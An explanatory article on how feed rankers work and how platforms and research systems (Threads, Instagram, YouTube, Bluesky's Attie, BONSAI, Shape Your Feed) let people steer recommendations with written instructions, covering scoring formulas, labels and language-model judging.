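# Steering feeds and recommendations with plain-language instructions

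## How does a feed ranker choose what to show?

Steering a feed with plain-language instructions means telling a recommendation system, in ordinary words, what to show more of, less of or never. Social networks, video apps and online shops hold far more items than anyone could look through, so they use software called a feed ranker to select and order items for each person. Most feed rankers rely on behavioural signals, such as clicks, likes and watch time, which companies treat as signs of interest. Since 2025, several platforms and research groups have also let people write instructions such as "more bicycle repair, no racing", which a language model or a classifier turns into a change in the ranking.

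How much an instruction can change a feed depends on the system that selects the posts. Instagram and X have both published descriptions of their systems, and the steps are much the same.

### From billions of posts to one screen

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has described its task as matching tens of billions of pieces of content with the interests of nearly 3 billion people. No company can run its best prediction model on every such pairing, so rankers work as a funnel. Early stages narrow the pool with rough methods that need little computation, and later stages apply more demanding methods to what remains. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes the funnel behind Explore, the part of Instagram where people go to discover something new.

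Suppose a stranger uploads a short video about restoring a bicycle, and a viewer who has liked a few repair videos opens Explore. The first step, retrieval, narrows billions of items to a few hundred or thousand candidates that may appear in the feed. Several sources supply these candidates. One may list posts that are popular nearby, another may find items similar to those the viewer has liked, saved or shared, and another may compare a numerical summary of the viewer with a summary of each item. Each source picks hundreds of items, and Meta mixes their output using adjustable weights. If no source picks the bicycle video, it never reaches the later steps.

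A light model then sorts the candidates and keeps the best 100. Meta trains it to predict which items a heavier model would rank highest. The heavier model estimates how likely the viewer is to click on the bicycle video, like it, or ask for less of its kind, and a formula combines these estimates into a score. Finally, a reranking step reorders the candidates. Rules at this step can remove or lower items that may be harmful, and can keep posts by the same author from appearing in a row.

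X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so outsiders can trace a post in more detail. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, used the 2025 release to trace how a paying subscriber's reply reaches a viewer who does not follow that subscriber. The For You timeline starts from about 1,700 candidates, and about 35 sources supply those from accounts the viewer does not follow. The reply must be less than 48 hours old, and the viewer must not have seen it already. A model predicts 15 kinds of engagement, and their weighted sum is the base score. That score is multiplied by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 0.5625 of it. X can then apply safety filters, and finally it mixes in advertisements and account suggestions. These are the defaults in the code. X can set other values on the live service,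 which Bekavac and Mayer could not see.

X has since rewritten the system. In the documentation for its May 2026 release, X (2026) says a single large neural network has replaced "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The system still narrows the pool of posts in stages. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code that X released in August 2026, it gathers a few thousand candidates, selects 50 and displays 35. The extra 15 replace any posts that visibility checks remove after the ranking.

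### One score out of many predictions

The usual scoring formula is a weighted sum. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, a method for steering recommendations with written requests, give it in this form:

score(u,i) = Σ w_k f_k(u,i)

In this formula, u is the person, i is the item, f_k(u,i) is the value of the kth signal for that person and item, w_k is the weight on that signal, and Σ means "add up over all k". Most signals are predicted probabilities, such as the chance that the person will like the item. Some don't depend on the person, for example the chance that the item breaks the platform's rules. When the predictions come from behavioural signals, the total is an engagement score.

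An example with two signals is enough to show how it works. The chance of a like has a weight of 1, and the chance of a tap on "see less" has a negative weight. The figures below are invented.

| Item | Chance of a like | Chance of "see less" | Score with weights 1 and −5 | Score with weights 1 and −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bicycle repair video | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.070 | 0.078 |
| Compilation of bicycle crashes | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.090 |

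The repair video comes first when "see less" has a weight of −5, but the crashes come first when it is −1, even though the viewer and the videos are the same in both columns. The order therefore depends on the weights, which the company chooses, as well as on the predictions. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms typically choose weights through A/B tests, giving different groups of users different values and comparing the results.

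The weights used in practice vary widely. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 weights in X's 2025 release, all set to zero by default, so they could learn nothing from them about the live service. The August 2026 release includes the parameters that weigh the signals, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. JOPR gives the weights as 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. The trade outlet Social Media Today lists −43 for "not interested", −59 for a mute and −234 for a report.

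JOPR explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of what other people have done. So one report does not cancel 468 likes, even though the weight for a report is 468 times the size of the weight for a like (234 versus 0.5). Reports are rare, so the predicted chance of one is tiny and needs a large multiplier to affect the score much. With the August weights, a 20% chance of a like adds 0.1 to the score, and a 0.2% chance of "not interested" subtracts nearly as much, 0.086.

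Such figures also go out of date quickly. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unofficial reading of a later release, Mick reports that the figure for "not interested" moved from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by late autumn, with a like at 0.708.

A ranker can also multiply its predictions instead of adding them. Instagram (2020) described a formula that takes the chance of a like and the chance that the viewer will *not* tap "not interested", raises each to a power that serves as its weight, and multiplies the results. A high chance of a like can make up for a fair chance of a "not interested" tap in a sum, but multiplying limits this because the score falls towards zero as that tap approaches certainty, however likely the like is.

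### Language models, classifiers and embeddings

An instruction is usually about what posts contain, but a record of likes and clicks has no words in it. The ranker therefore needs some way to connect "bicycle repair" with a particular video.

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can take a description of a post and a question, such as whether the post is about racing, and produce an answer or a rating. It is flexible because anyone can change the question, but each judgment takes computing time.

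A classifier is a model that assigns an item to a category, such as political or not political. It may be a small model built for that one distinction or a language model given a fixed question. X's 2025 code can attach 13 annotations from the company's language model, Grok, to each post, including spam, violence and low quality. Bekavac and Mayer point out that the release doesn't define these labels. A person who filters by "low quality" is therefore using the platform's meaning of the term, which they may not know.

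An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an item, arranged so that similar things lie close together. Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the viewer's embedding is (0.9, 0.1), the bicycle video's is (0.8, 0.2) and a football clip's is (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying the viewer's numbers by each video's, position by position, and adding the results gives 0.74 for the bicycle video and 0.18 for the football clip, so the bicycle video is the better match. Embeddings can also capture connections that keywords miss. *How to Fight Clickbait*, from the newsletter ByteByteGo, gives the example of "electrical engineering", which a keyword system links only to posts containing those words, while an embedding from a language model can also link it to the power grid.

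In a two-encoder model (engineers often say "two-tower"), one network embeds the person or the instruction, another embeds the item, and a single multiplication of this kind compares them. Because the item embeddings don't depend on the viewer, Meta can compute and store them ahead of time, then compute only the viewer's side when the viewer opens the app. However, the model can't use facts about the pair, such as how this viewer has interacted with this author before, which Meta's engineers say are usually the most powerful features. Two-encoder models therefore do the early, rough sorting, and heavier models take over afterwards.

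A ranker can be built from language-model technology and still take no instructions. X adapted its 2026 ranking network from Grok, but the network works from the viewer's history of likes, replies and shares. Its list of scoring inputs doesn't include anything the viewer might write about their own feed.

### Older controls

Revealed preferences are inferred from a person's behaviour, while stated preferences are what the person says they want. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who would like thoughtful, long history videos but has not typically watched any. A ranker that learns from behaviour is unlikely to show them to that person. Researchers disagree about which kind of preference to trust more, but platforms mostly use the scoring formula above with revealed preferences.

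Platforms have long offered some ways to state a preference without writing a sentence. The bluntest is to leave the ranked feed. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* describes a "Following" view that shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. People can also filter posts by muting words or blocking accounts. On X, these filters remove posts before the scoring step, so no engagement score can bring them back. Muting is reliable but literal. Muting "race" would remove a post about race relations but keep a video of a sprint finish whose caption lacks the word. Topic lists avoid that problem, but people can choose only from the topics the company has listed, which may include "cycling" but almost certainly not "bicycle repair without racing".

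Feed rankers can also use input from buttons on individual posts. Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (October 2022) announced two such buttons, "Show more" and "Show less". Tapping "Show more" temporarily raised the ranking score of that post and posts like it, and tapping "Show less" temporarily lowered it. Meta did not specify in the announcement how large the change was or how long it lasted. By March 2025 it had renamed the buttons "Interested" and "Not interested".

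The phrase "posts like it" is ambiguous. A viewer who taps "Show less" on the compilation of crashes may be tired of bicycles, may dislike the account that posted it, or may enjoy cycling but find the gloating commentary unpleasant. Each reason calls for a different change to the feed, but the tap doesn't show which one applies. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which describes Meta's own system for steering a feed by text and voice, criticizes existing controls because a "Show Less" tap is too coarse to separate topic, creator and tone. The platform has to use its own measure of similarity instead. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* tells users that after "Not Interested" the system "will attempt to filter out similar content", but doesn't explain what counts as similar.

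A tap on "not interested" can also have a slower effect. X's ranker predicts how likely the viewer is to tap it for each candidate, and it probably learns to do this from past taps. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* treated the high weight on this prediction in an earlier release of the code as good news, because users could improve their feeds by spending some time on negative feedback. This takes patience, and the model still has to infer from a series of taps what the user could have stated in one sentence. According to earlier research cited by Carroll and colleagues, people rarely use such controls and often get little from them.

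### Where an instruction can enter

A written instruction can act on the same machinery at several points, and what it can achieve differs a good deal between them.

An instruction can change which sources the feed draws from. For "only people I follow," the platform can switch off the sources that supply strangers' posts, without needing to understand the content. For "fewer strangers," it could reduce the share of posts from those sources.

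At retrieval, an instruction can work as a search. The system embeds "bicycle repair" and fetches the items with the nearest embeddings. Shape Your Feed does something similar: when a person states a new positive interest, it searches the stock of content in the background and keeps the results ready to mix into the feed. Carroll and colleagues argue that access to this step matters a great deal, because reranking cannot help if the pool of candidates is too limited. If only two of 1,700 candidates deal with bicycle repair, reranking can move only those two videos to the top.

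At the scoring stage, the instruction adds a term to each item's score. A model estimates how well the item matches the instruction, and a control weight sets how much this match score counts relative to the engagement score. This works well for "more" and "less", which are matters of degree, but badly for "never", because a low score only moves a post down the list. The post may still appear if the remaining candidates score even lower.

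Filtering is the natural stage for applying "never" instructions. The filter works like a muted word, except that a model judges the content instead of looking for a literal match. Xu and colleagues remove any candidate whose match score falls below a threshold. But a filter can only remove posts, and a wrong judgment does more harm here than in scoring because the viewer never sees the post and has no chance to object.

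Finally, an instruction can enter the behaviour record that the ranker learns from. Xu and colleagues describe feeding what their system gathers from people's requests back into the main ranking model, so that later predictions reflect those requests. This takes effect more slowly than adding a term to the score, and the effect is harder to trace to any one instruction. Even without this step, once an instruction has put more repair videos in front of the viewer, the ranker learns from the viewer's clicks and skips on them.

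## What can people write to their feeds today?

Since late 2025, Meta, YouTube, Google and the social network Bluesky have released or begun testing features that let people describe the feed they want. A request for more bicycle repair and no racing would work differently on each. On Threads, for example, the request expires within days, while YouTube builds a second feed beside the usual one.

### Requests that expire

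Dear Algo is the first written control on Threads, Meta's text-based rival to X. A user writes "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what they want to see more or less of, and their feed changes for three days. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* gives the examples of following a live basketball game and avoiding talk of a TV show that the user hasn't caught up on. Anyone who reposts the request applies it to their own feed. According to PhoneArena's *Threads users in the US can now ask Dear Algo*, Meta based the feature on things people were already posting. Meta first tested it in New Zealand and Australia in December 2025, then added the UK, and opened it to US users in February 2026.

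In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, says that a posted request goes through an approval step, after which the feed should change, "ideally" within minutes. Posts that appear because of the request carry a line of text saying so. Social Media Today's *Threads Expands Manual Algorithm Control Option* reports that users can look up their active requests and remove them early.

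A public request to see less of something can reveal a good deal about the person who makes it. In June 2026 Meta added a private version, Your Algo, which it announced in *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026). Only the user can see these requests, and can choose whether each one lasts one, three or seven days. Users manage their public and private requests in one place. Your Algo launched in the US, Canada, the UK, Australia and New Zealand.

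Meta says requests on Threads expire after three days because the app is for current conversations, and Hayes said the limit might change once his team knew what worked best. Social Media Today suspects that Meta would rather have people go back to its own recommendations, which keep them in the app for longer. That is a guess about motives, and Meta's other apps are some evidence against it, since Meta mentions no expiry date for the topics people enter on Instagram or Facebook.

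A request disappears after three days, but its effects can last longer. Hayes said that if people engage with a lot of the posts they asked for, this "should teach the main algo" to keep showing such posts. The likes and replies the request produced stay in the behavioural record.

### Interests that stay on file

Instagram's Your Algorithm is a list of topics that the user can edit. Instagram tested it in October 2025, according to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), which the company has kept updating, covers the later steps. The list first applied to Reels, the short-video section, for US users on 10 December 2025. Instagram extended it to Explore in April 2026 and to the main feed on 10 June, by which time it was available worldwide in English.

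The list shows an AI-generated summary of the topics that shape a person's recommendations. People can type in topics they want more or less of. A change made in Reels also applies in Explore and the main feed. A post that appears because of one of these interests has a label such as "From Running", which the user can tap to find similar posts or change the preference. People can also share their list to their Story, a temporary post for friends and followers.

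Instagram began with topics because language models had recently made it possible to describe clusters of similar content in plain language. Goodwin reports this explanation from Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, in *Instagram now lets users tell the algorithm what they want*. Rankers could group similar posts long before this, but users can't read or correct a group that exists only as embeddings.

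Facebook's version, also named Your Algorithm, followed on 13 October 2026. People can add topics to a list of interests or a "not interested in" list, and they can also describe the feed they want in their own words. When someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, Facebook may now ask what they liked or disliked, and they can answer in a sentence. The viewer who was tired of the gloating commentary in the bicycle-crash video could give that as the reason.

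Meta says recommendations respond within the same session, and that the ranking combines the text with what Facebook already infers from behaviour. Meta does not mention Shape Your Feed, its published research system, in the announcement, so it is unclear whether the product runs on it.

Google has taken a similar approach with Discover, the feed of articles and videos in its mobile app. In *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News*, Loew (2026), a general manager at Google, announced on 20 August that users would be able to type requests "in the coming days" and that Discover would remember them. Her examples are kitchen renovation ideas, but only eco-friendly ones, and videos about weekend road trips without camping. Both combine a topic with a condition, which is hard to express by picking topics from a list. 9to5Google adds that Google can ask follow-up questions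 and that testing began in 2025.

An outside analytics company tracked Discover's request feature for six months. According to its report, 1492.vision's *The prompt-driven feed leaves the labs* (2026), Google turns each request into "see more" and "see less" actions and applies them when the feed refreshes. The company also found that most of the content arriving this way had almost never circulated in Discover before. If that is right, a request affects which content is retrieved as well as the order of existing candidates. Google has not confirmed either finding.

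### Separate feeds

YouTube launched "Your custom feed" in the US on 27 May 2026 as a second feed next to the normal Home feed. The user types a description, such as guided meditations under ten minutes for unwinding after work, or picks one that YouTube suggests. Each account can have one custom feed, which is private. The user can rewrite the description at any time, and it expires after 30 days without use. YouTube can also refuse descriptions that break its content rules, as the marketing news site PPC Land reports.

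It is less clear how permanent the feature is. Android Authority's *YouTube now lets you create a 'custom feed' about anything you want* (2026) reported that YouTube had announced it as a new feature rather than a limited experiment. But in August 2026 YouTube's help page still described it as experimental and available only in English in the United States, and warned that this could change.

Bluesky already let people build and share custom feeds, but building one required programming. In Attie, a separate app that Bluesky presented in March 2026, users instead describe the posts they want, and Anthropic's language model Claude builds the feed. One sample request on the app's website is for electronic music from people in the user's network. Attie was open only to invited users at launch.

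Reports differ on where the finished feeds work. The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* says they work in Bluesky and other apps built on the same open protocol. According to heise online's *Bluesky introduces AI assistant "Attie" for custom social feeds*, people could at first view them only in Attie, and Bluesky had not said when they would be available elsewhere. Bluesky also plans to let people build entire social apps by describing them. It had not decided whether to charge for Attie.

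X uses its language model, Grok, in a control that doesn't involve writing. Its Custom Timelines, announced in April 2026, let users pin a topic to their home tab from a list of more than 75, including design, robotics and real estate. MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users* (2026) reports that early access went to paying subscribers on iPhones. Kumari's *X introduces Grok AI-powered 'Custom Timelines' for personalised feeds* explains that Grok analyses the posts and X combines the result with its usual recommendation system. X says this works better for topics the user already engages with, so newcomers to a subject probably get a weaker feed than enthusiasts. On the same day, X began letting people snooze topics such as politics or sports in the For You timeline. Two months later, The Next Web's *Threads hits 500 million users, and adds a feed control* still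 described Your Algo as something X didn't have.

### How the controls compare

In the table below, a dash means that the announcements and reports cited above give no detail.

| Product | What people enter | Feed affected | How long it lasts | Who can see it | Can users view and edit it? | What the company discloses about ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dear Algo (Threads) | Free text about topics | Main feed | 3 days | Everyone | View and delete | Labels on resulting posts |
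| Your Algo (Threads) | Topics to see more or less of | Main feed | 1, 3 or 7 days | Only the user | Yes | — |
| Your Algorithm (Instagram) | Typed topics | Main feed, Reels and Explore | No expiry given | The user, unless they share it | Yes | Labels on recommended posts |
| Your Algorithm (Facebook) | Topic lists and free text | Main feed and Reels | No expiry given | — | Topics, yes; free text, — | Text combined with behavioural signals; effect within the session |
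| Discover requests (Google) | Free text | Main Discover feed | Google remembers them; no expiry given | — | — | Feed adjusts "on the fly" |
| Your custom feed (YouTube) | Free text | Separate feed | Until 30 days without use | Only the user | Yes | — |
| Attie (Bluesky) | Free text | Separate feed | — | — | — | — |
| Custom Timelines (X) | Choice of 75+ topics | Separate feed | — | — | — | Grok's analysis combined with past activity |

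None of the company announcements and help pages described here gives the control weight for an instruction. Meta's public description of Explore comes nearest. The version dated 22 June 2026 lists a control named "Tune Your Algorithm", which lets users tell the system what to show more or less of. It also names dozens of signals behind the ranker's predictions, including watch time, likes and profile visits, but none is a topic the user has typed in. Meta says these are only some of the significant signals, so typed topics may well have an effect that it hasn't described.

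The labels on Threads and Instagram are the most direct evidence users get of what a request did. They show which posts a request for more of something brought in, but not the effect of a request for less, because posts kept out of the feed can't be labeled.

### Requests that didn't work

A reporter for the technology site Engadget tried to add "posts from people I follow" to the interests on Instagram, but the app didn't allow that or a request for fewer ads. The reporter described both limits in *Don't like your Facebook feed?*. Bell (2026) had put the first limit in the headline of *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* when the feature reached the main feed.

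The way Instagram builds its feed probably explains both refusals. Meta says the system that ranks posts from followed accounts doesn't supply the feed's suggested posts or ads, and it doesn't list Your Algorithm among the controls for followed accounts. The main-feed extension therefore seems to steer suggested posts but not friends' posts or ads. Users who want to see only followed accounts can still switch to the "Following" view.

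Mosseri wrote, in remarks quoted by Social Media Today, that following an account used to be a meaningful way to shape one's feed, but that this "quietly stopped working" as recommendations took over. Goodwin reports that Instagram is developing controls for people, moods and types of content, but these were only plans in June 2026. Facebook's free-text box might already accept broader requests. The Engadget reporter wondered whether "less AI-generated content" would work there, but didn't yet have the feature.

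Even when an app accepts a request, the results may not match it. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter who had added "snowboarding" found that the very next visit to Reels opened with a freestyle skiing clip that Instagram had mislabeled "snowboarding".

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Discover Tailor Your Feed With Natural Language* describes a user who tested Google's feature before its general release. The tester asked for more from that publication, which they already followed but rarely saw in Discover. Google first showed articles on related subjects and nothing from the publication. After a refresh, it showed several of the publication's posts on X. The tester concluded that Google was treating the publisher's name partly as a topic, which is reasonable but based on only one request.

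To use YouTube's feature, viewers must be signed in and have both watch history and search history turned on. PPC Land reasons that the system needs these records to interpret a prompt, and points out that anyone who has paused them for privacy can't use the feature. One early user complained in YouTube's forum that the suggestions were mostly irrelevant and had no connection with their history. This suggests that having history turned on doesn't guarantee a good match, though a single complaint can't show how common the problem is.

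### Watch history and advertising

YouTube adds videos watched in the custom feed to the viewer's ordinary watch history, and says they may influence the main Home recommendations. A parent who sets up a feed of cartoons for a train journey may therefore find cartoons on Home the following week, and deleting the prompt wouldn't remove those videos from the history.

YouTube says that videos in a custom feed earn money for their creators as they would on Home. PPC Land reports that advertisers can still target viewers by identity and history. It adds that YouTube's documentation at launch didn't cover whether the company would ever give advertisers or creators information about the interests people state in their prompts. Because an instruction changes what a person watches, it can affect the ads they see even if no advertiser learns what they wrote.

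Requests can also affect ads indirectly on Meta's apps. Instagram said on a May 2024 help page that it could choose ads using people's activity, including the posts they like, and the content of posts they make or interact with on Instagram and Facebook. If someone asks for bicycle repair and then likes the videos that appear, that description covers those likes. However, the page is older than all of these features and doesn't settle whether Meta may also use the typed topic itself to choose ads. It also doesn't cover posts on Threads, where anyone, including advertisers, can read a Dear Algo request.

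## How does a model judge posts against an instruction?

To find posts that fit a written instruction, a ranker can translate the instruction into labels that classifiers have already attached to posts, or it can have a language model read each candidate post alongside the instruction and score the match. Reusing labels takes little compute, because a classifier labels a post once and the ranker can apply the result to every viewer. Reading each candidate takes far more compute, but it can handle requests that nobody anticipated.

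### Translating an instruction into labels

A user might ask for "more bicycle repair, no racing" on a platform whose classifiers rate every post for cycling, how-to content and competition. A language model could translate the request into a weight for each label, such as +1 for cycling, +1 for how-to content and −1 for competition. The ranker can then score each post as a weighted sum of its ratings, without using the request's wording again. The ratings below are invented and run from 0 to 6.

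| Item | Cycling | How-to | Competition | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bicycle repair tutorial | 5 | 6 | 0 | 11 |
| Bread-baking tutorial | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Quiet ride along a canal | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Roadside repair during a race | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The repair tutorial scores highest by a wide margin, but baking bread scores higher than riding a bicycle because a weighted sum can't express that how-to content matters only when it is about bicycles. The race video scores lowest but stays in the feed, so enforcing the "no" in the instruction still requires a filter.

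Some of the most detailed research on labels concerns values rather than topics. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) describes a reranker for X built around the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic human values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. OpenAI's GPT-4o receives a post's text, images and links, along with definitions of the values and two worked examples, and rates the post from 0 to 6 on each value. The user sets a slider for each value between −1 and 1, and these settings are the weights in the same kind of sum.

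Tied posts keep the order X gave them. Otherwise the reranking does not use the engagement score, although every candidate has already passed through X's ranker.

Users of this system move sliders rather than write instructions. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest written input as a next step, because sliders can't express conditions, such as wanting to see caring and societal security only in political posts. The scoring rule would also have to change, because 19 weights can't represent such a condition either.

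The model's labels are about as close to the average human rating as one person's ratings are. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people on a seven-point scale. The model's rating differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on average, and an individual rater differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07. A viewer whose idea of "tradition" is far from the average will find many labels wrong.

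A rating of 0 can also mean either that a post has nothing to do with a value or that it opposes the value. Someone who sets tradition to −1 will push down posts that support it, but they can't use the same slider to raise posts that criticize it, because those get the same 0 as unrelated posts.

To test whether people could recognize the result, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed each of 141 people two feeds made from that person's own X posts. One was in X's order, and the other was ranked by a value the person had rated highly in a questionnaire. Participants picked the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 89.7% for caring but 47.1% for "interpersonal conformity" (avoiding upsetting other people). In a second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognized their feed 72.6% of the time, compared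 with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. Written requests often contain several wishes, so a system that blends labels in this way may produce feeds that people have trouble connecting with what they wrote. Neither experiment measured which feed people preferred.

### When no label fits

*Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) addresses missing labels by offering more of them. Its library for X has 78 values drawn from six earlier lists, including general theories from psychology and a study of what Reddit communities care about. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, rates each post as 0, 1 or 2 on every value the user has switched on, and the user's sliders again set the weights. In a check of 12 values against human raters, the model was right about whether a value was present 81.2% of the time, with accuracy for individual values ranging from 68.8% to 100%.

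Labels on individual posts can't capture qualities of a whole feed. When Kolluri and colleagues cut down the 145 values in the six lists, they dropped "Diversity of Content" because nobody can identify it from a single post. A language model that reads posts one at a time has the same difficulty when a viewer asks not to see the same kind of video five times in a row.

That step and two similar ones left 111 values. The researchers then merged any pair that tended to appear in the same posts (a correlation of 0.6 or more), keeping whichever came first in their list. This makes the library easier to browse, but it removes distinctions between things that usually occur together. If most cycling posts on a platform were about racing, a rule like this could merge "cycling" with "racing", and users could no longer ask for one without the other.

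Kolluri and colleagues gave most of the 257 people in their experiment only one of the six lists and asked what was missing. Of the 84 answers that named something, both researchers who checked them judged that 55 (65.5%) had a counterpart in the full library. Nothing in the library covered "great wealth accumulation" or "queerness". The 65.5% figure is rough because the two researchers agreed only moderately and a counterpart could be quite distant. For a participant who wanted "art and literature values", the suggestions included "A World of Beauty" and "Imaginative", neither of which would reliably pick out a review of a grim novel.

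When no label fits, a system can choose a broader label, combine several related ones or ignore that part of the request. If the nearest label is "cycling", a viewer who wanted bike repair also gets races. The viewer probably won't know which option the system chose unless it shows how it translated the request into labels.

Alexandria labels posts on demand, while the user waits five to ten seconds for a batch of about 70. Adding a new label is easy because it only takes a definition, and Kolluri and colleagues propose letting users add their own values. A definition that a user writes for their own feed is very close to an instruction, so a model that checks posts against it is doing the same task as the next group of systems.

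### Reading each post beside the instruction

*BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that builds Bluesky feeds from written descriptions. The system has separate modules for planning, sourcing, curating and ranking. The researchers tried it out with 15 users.

The planning module turns the description into a draft configuration. For "bicycle repair tips, no racing", GPT-4o would produce a few single-word search terms, probably starting with "bicycle" and "repair". The system matches these against the titles and descriptions of 1,277 existing feeds, 300 lists and 205 starter packs, which are ready-made sets of accounts. It suggests sources and writes short prompts under two headings, "Include posts about" and "Limit posts about". The user can edit all of this and marks each prompt as "strongly prefer", "prefer", "show less often" or "never show".

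The sourcing module then collects up to 100 candidate posts per source from the past 96 hours, and checks for new ones every 30 minutes after that. A repair video from an account outside the chosen sources can't appear, however well it fits the instruction.

In the curating module, GPT-4o reads each candidate's text and images along with the user's prompts and gives it a score from 0 to 10. Posts that fit a "strongly prefer" prompt should get 8 to 10, and those that fit "prefer" should get 5 to 7. Posts about things the user hasn't mentioned get 3 or 4, and those that fit "show less often" get 1 or 2. The system removes anything with a 0.

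El Malki and colleagues also published the prompt that GPT-4o receives, which contains instructions that the user never gave. It tells the model to include neutral posts "liberally" for diversity, and to give a doubtful post a 3 instead of excluding it. A person who wants only posts about bicycle repair may therefore see other subjects. The prompt also treats "show less often" more harshly than the scale suggests, telling the model to exclude such posts unless they are particularly relevant or of high quality. In a system like this, the effect of asking for less of something depends on the developers' wording as well as the user's.

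Finally, the ranking module makes three lists of the remaining posts, ordered by match score, recency and popularity. Popularity is the number of likes, plus three times the reposts, plus twice the replies. A post's final score is the weighted sum of its positions in the three lists, and the lowest score comes first. With weights of 0.6 for match, 0.2 for recency and 0.2 for popularity, a post that is 1st for match, 8th for recency and 10th for popularity gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.2. A post that is 4th, 2nd and 1st gets 3.0 and goes above it, although it fits the request less well. With weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the first post gets 1.8 and the second gets 3.75, so the better match goes on top. Users set these weights by choosing one of four presets, such as "Focused" and "Trending".

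Using positions instead of raw scores keeps a viral post with 50,000 likes from overwhelming everything else, but it discards the size of the differences between scores. If the best match scores 10, it is one place ahead of the next post whether that post scores 9 or 4.

El Malki and colleagues had seven annotators judge 420 posts from 14 randomly chosen feeds against the feeds' prompts. The annotators rated 70% as relevant or perfectly relevant and 16% as not relevant, and said 7% should have been excluded. Some of the irrelevant posts may be there because the system deliberately includes neutral content. The 7%, about 29 posts, is harder to excuse because users had asked not to see them. The annotators looked only at posts that reached the feed, so their ratings don't measure how many relevant posts the system missed. They also hadn't written the prompts themselves.

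A language model can only judge what it receives. One participant asked Bonsai for new accounts followed by people they already followed, and for more users near them. Bonsai had no data on where accounts or posts came from and no way to suggest accounts based on existing ones, but it still returned a feed without making clear that it couldn't carry out the request. El Malki and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also don't expect a large platform to adopt the design directly, because running a large model on every post is slow and expensive. With ten sources, the model could have to make 1,000 separate judgments before a user sees their first feed.

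### Building a profile from requests

Meta's research system, Shape Your Feed, has a tighter time limit and receives requests piecemeal. A Bonsai user sits down to configure a feed, while a Shape Your Feed user might type a preference in the settings one day and complain to Meta's voice assistant the next. Users can also tap buttons under a post to choose from reasons, suggested by a language model, why they might like or dislike it. The system combines all of this into a preference profile, a stored text that lists the person's interests and dislikes and the strength of each.

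A component called the orchestrator reads each message and separates requests about the feed from other messages, such as general questions for the assistant. Intent detection then turns the request into an explicit statement of what the user wants. For example, the complaint "not another one of these" under a compilation of bicycle crashes might become "less crash footage" or "fewer bicycles", and the later steps depend on which one the model picks.

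Next, a language model updates the profile using the new statement, the existing profile and a record of earlier requests. Xu and colleagues list four operations for this step. The examples below are invented.

| Operation | What it does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| De-duplication | Merges similar requests | "Fixing bikes" and "bicycle repair" become one entry |
| Strengthening | Gives recurring topics more emphasis | Repeated requests for repair videos make that interest stronger |
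| Conflict resolution | Removes contradictory records | "More racing" cancels an earlier "no racing" |
| Semantic expansion | Adds related interests | "Bicycle repair" leads to "wheel building" |

Merging and strengthening are fairly safe, but resolving conflicts and expansion can change what the person meant. Someone who has asked for no racing and then asks for Tour de France highlights in July may want a three-week exception rather than a new rule. Xu and colleagues don't explain how the system decides which of two conflicting records to keep. Expansion is risky because it adds interests the person never mentioned. For example, a cyclist with a broken gear cable may not be interested in building wheels.

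A plain-text profile at least lets people find and correct such mistakes. A person can read "interested in wheel building" and delete it. Xu and colleagues require that users be able to view and change what the system has inferred. The scoring model can also read the profile instead of months of old requests. However, errors stay in the profile and affect every feed until somebody notices them.

We don't know how often the profile gets people wrong. Xu and colleagues report checking components of this kind with judge models, which are large language models that grade other models' output, but they publish offline results only for the model that scores posts against a finished profile. If intent detection has turned "less crash footage" into "fewer bicycles", the scoring model can follow the profile perfectly and still remove the repair videos.

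### Fetching and scoring candidates

After the background search for a new positive interest, a light ranking model estimates how much the person would engage with each result, and the system mixes only the top few into the feed. Predictions from past behaviour therefore affect which repair videos can appear, even for someone who asked for them because their feed had never shown any.

The production ranker represents posts as codes and lists of numbers, which a language model can't interpret. The system therefore has to convert them into words, such as topic names and details about the creator, before putting them in a prompt with the profile. This conversion brings back some of the weakness of fixed labels. If a video's description contains only "cycling" and the creator's name, the model can't tell whether the video shows a repair or a race. Xu and colleagues give topics and creators only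 as examples, so the real descriptions may well be richer.

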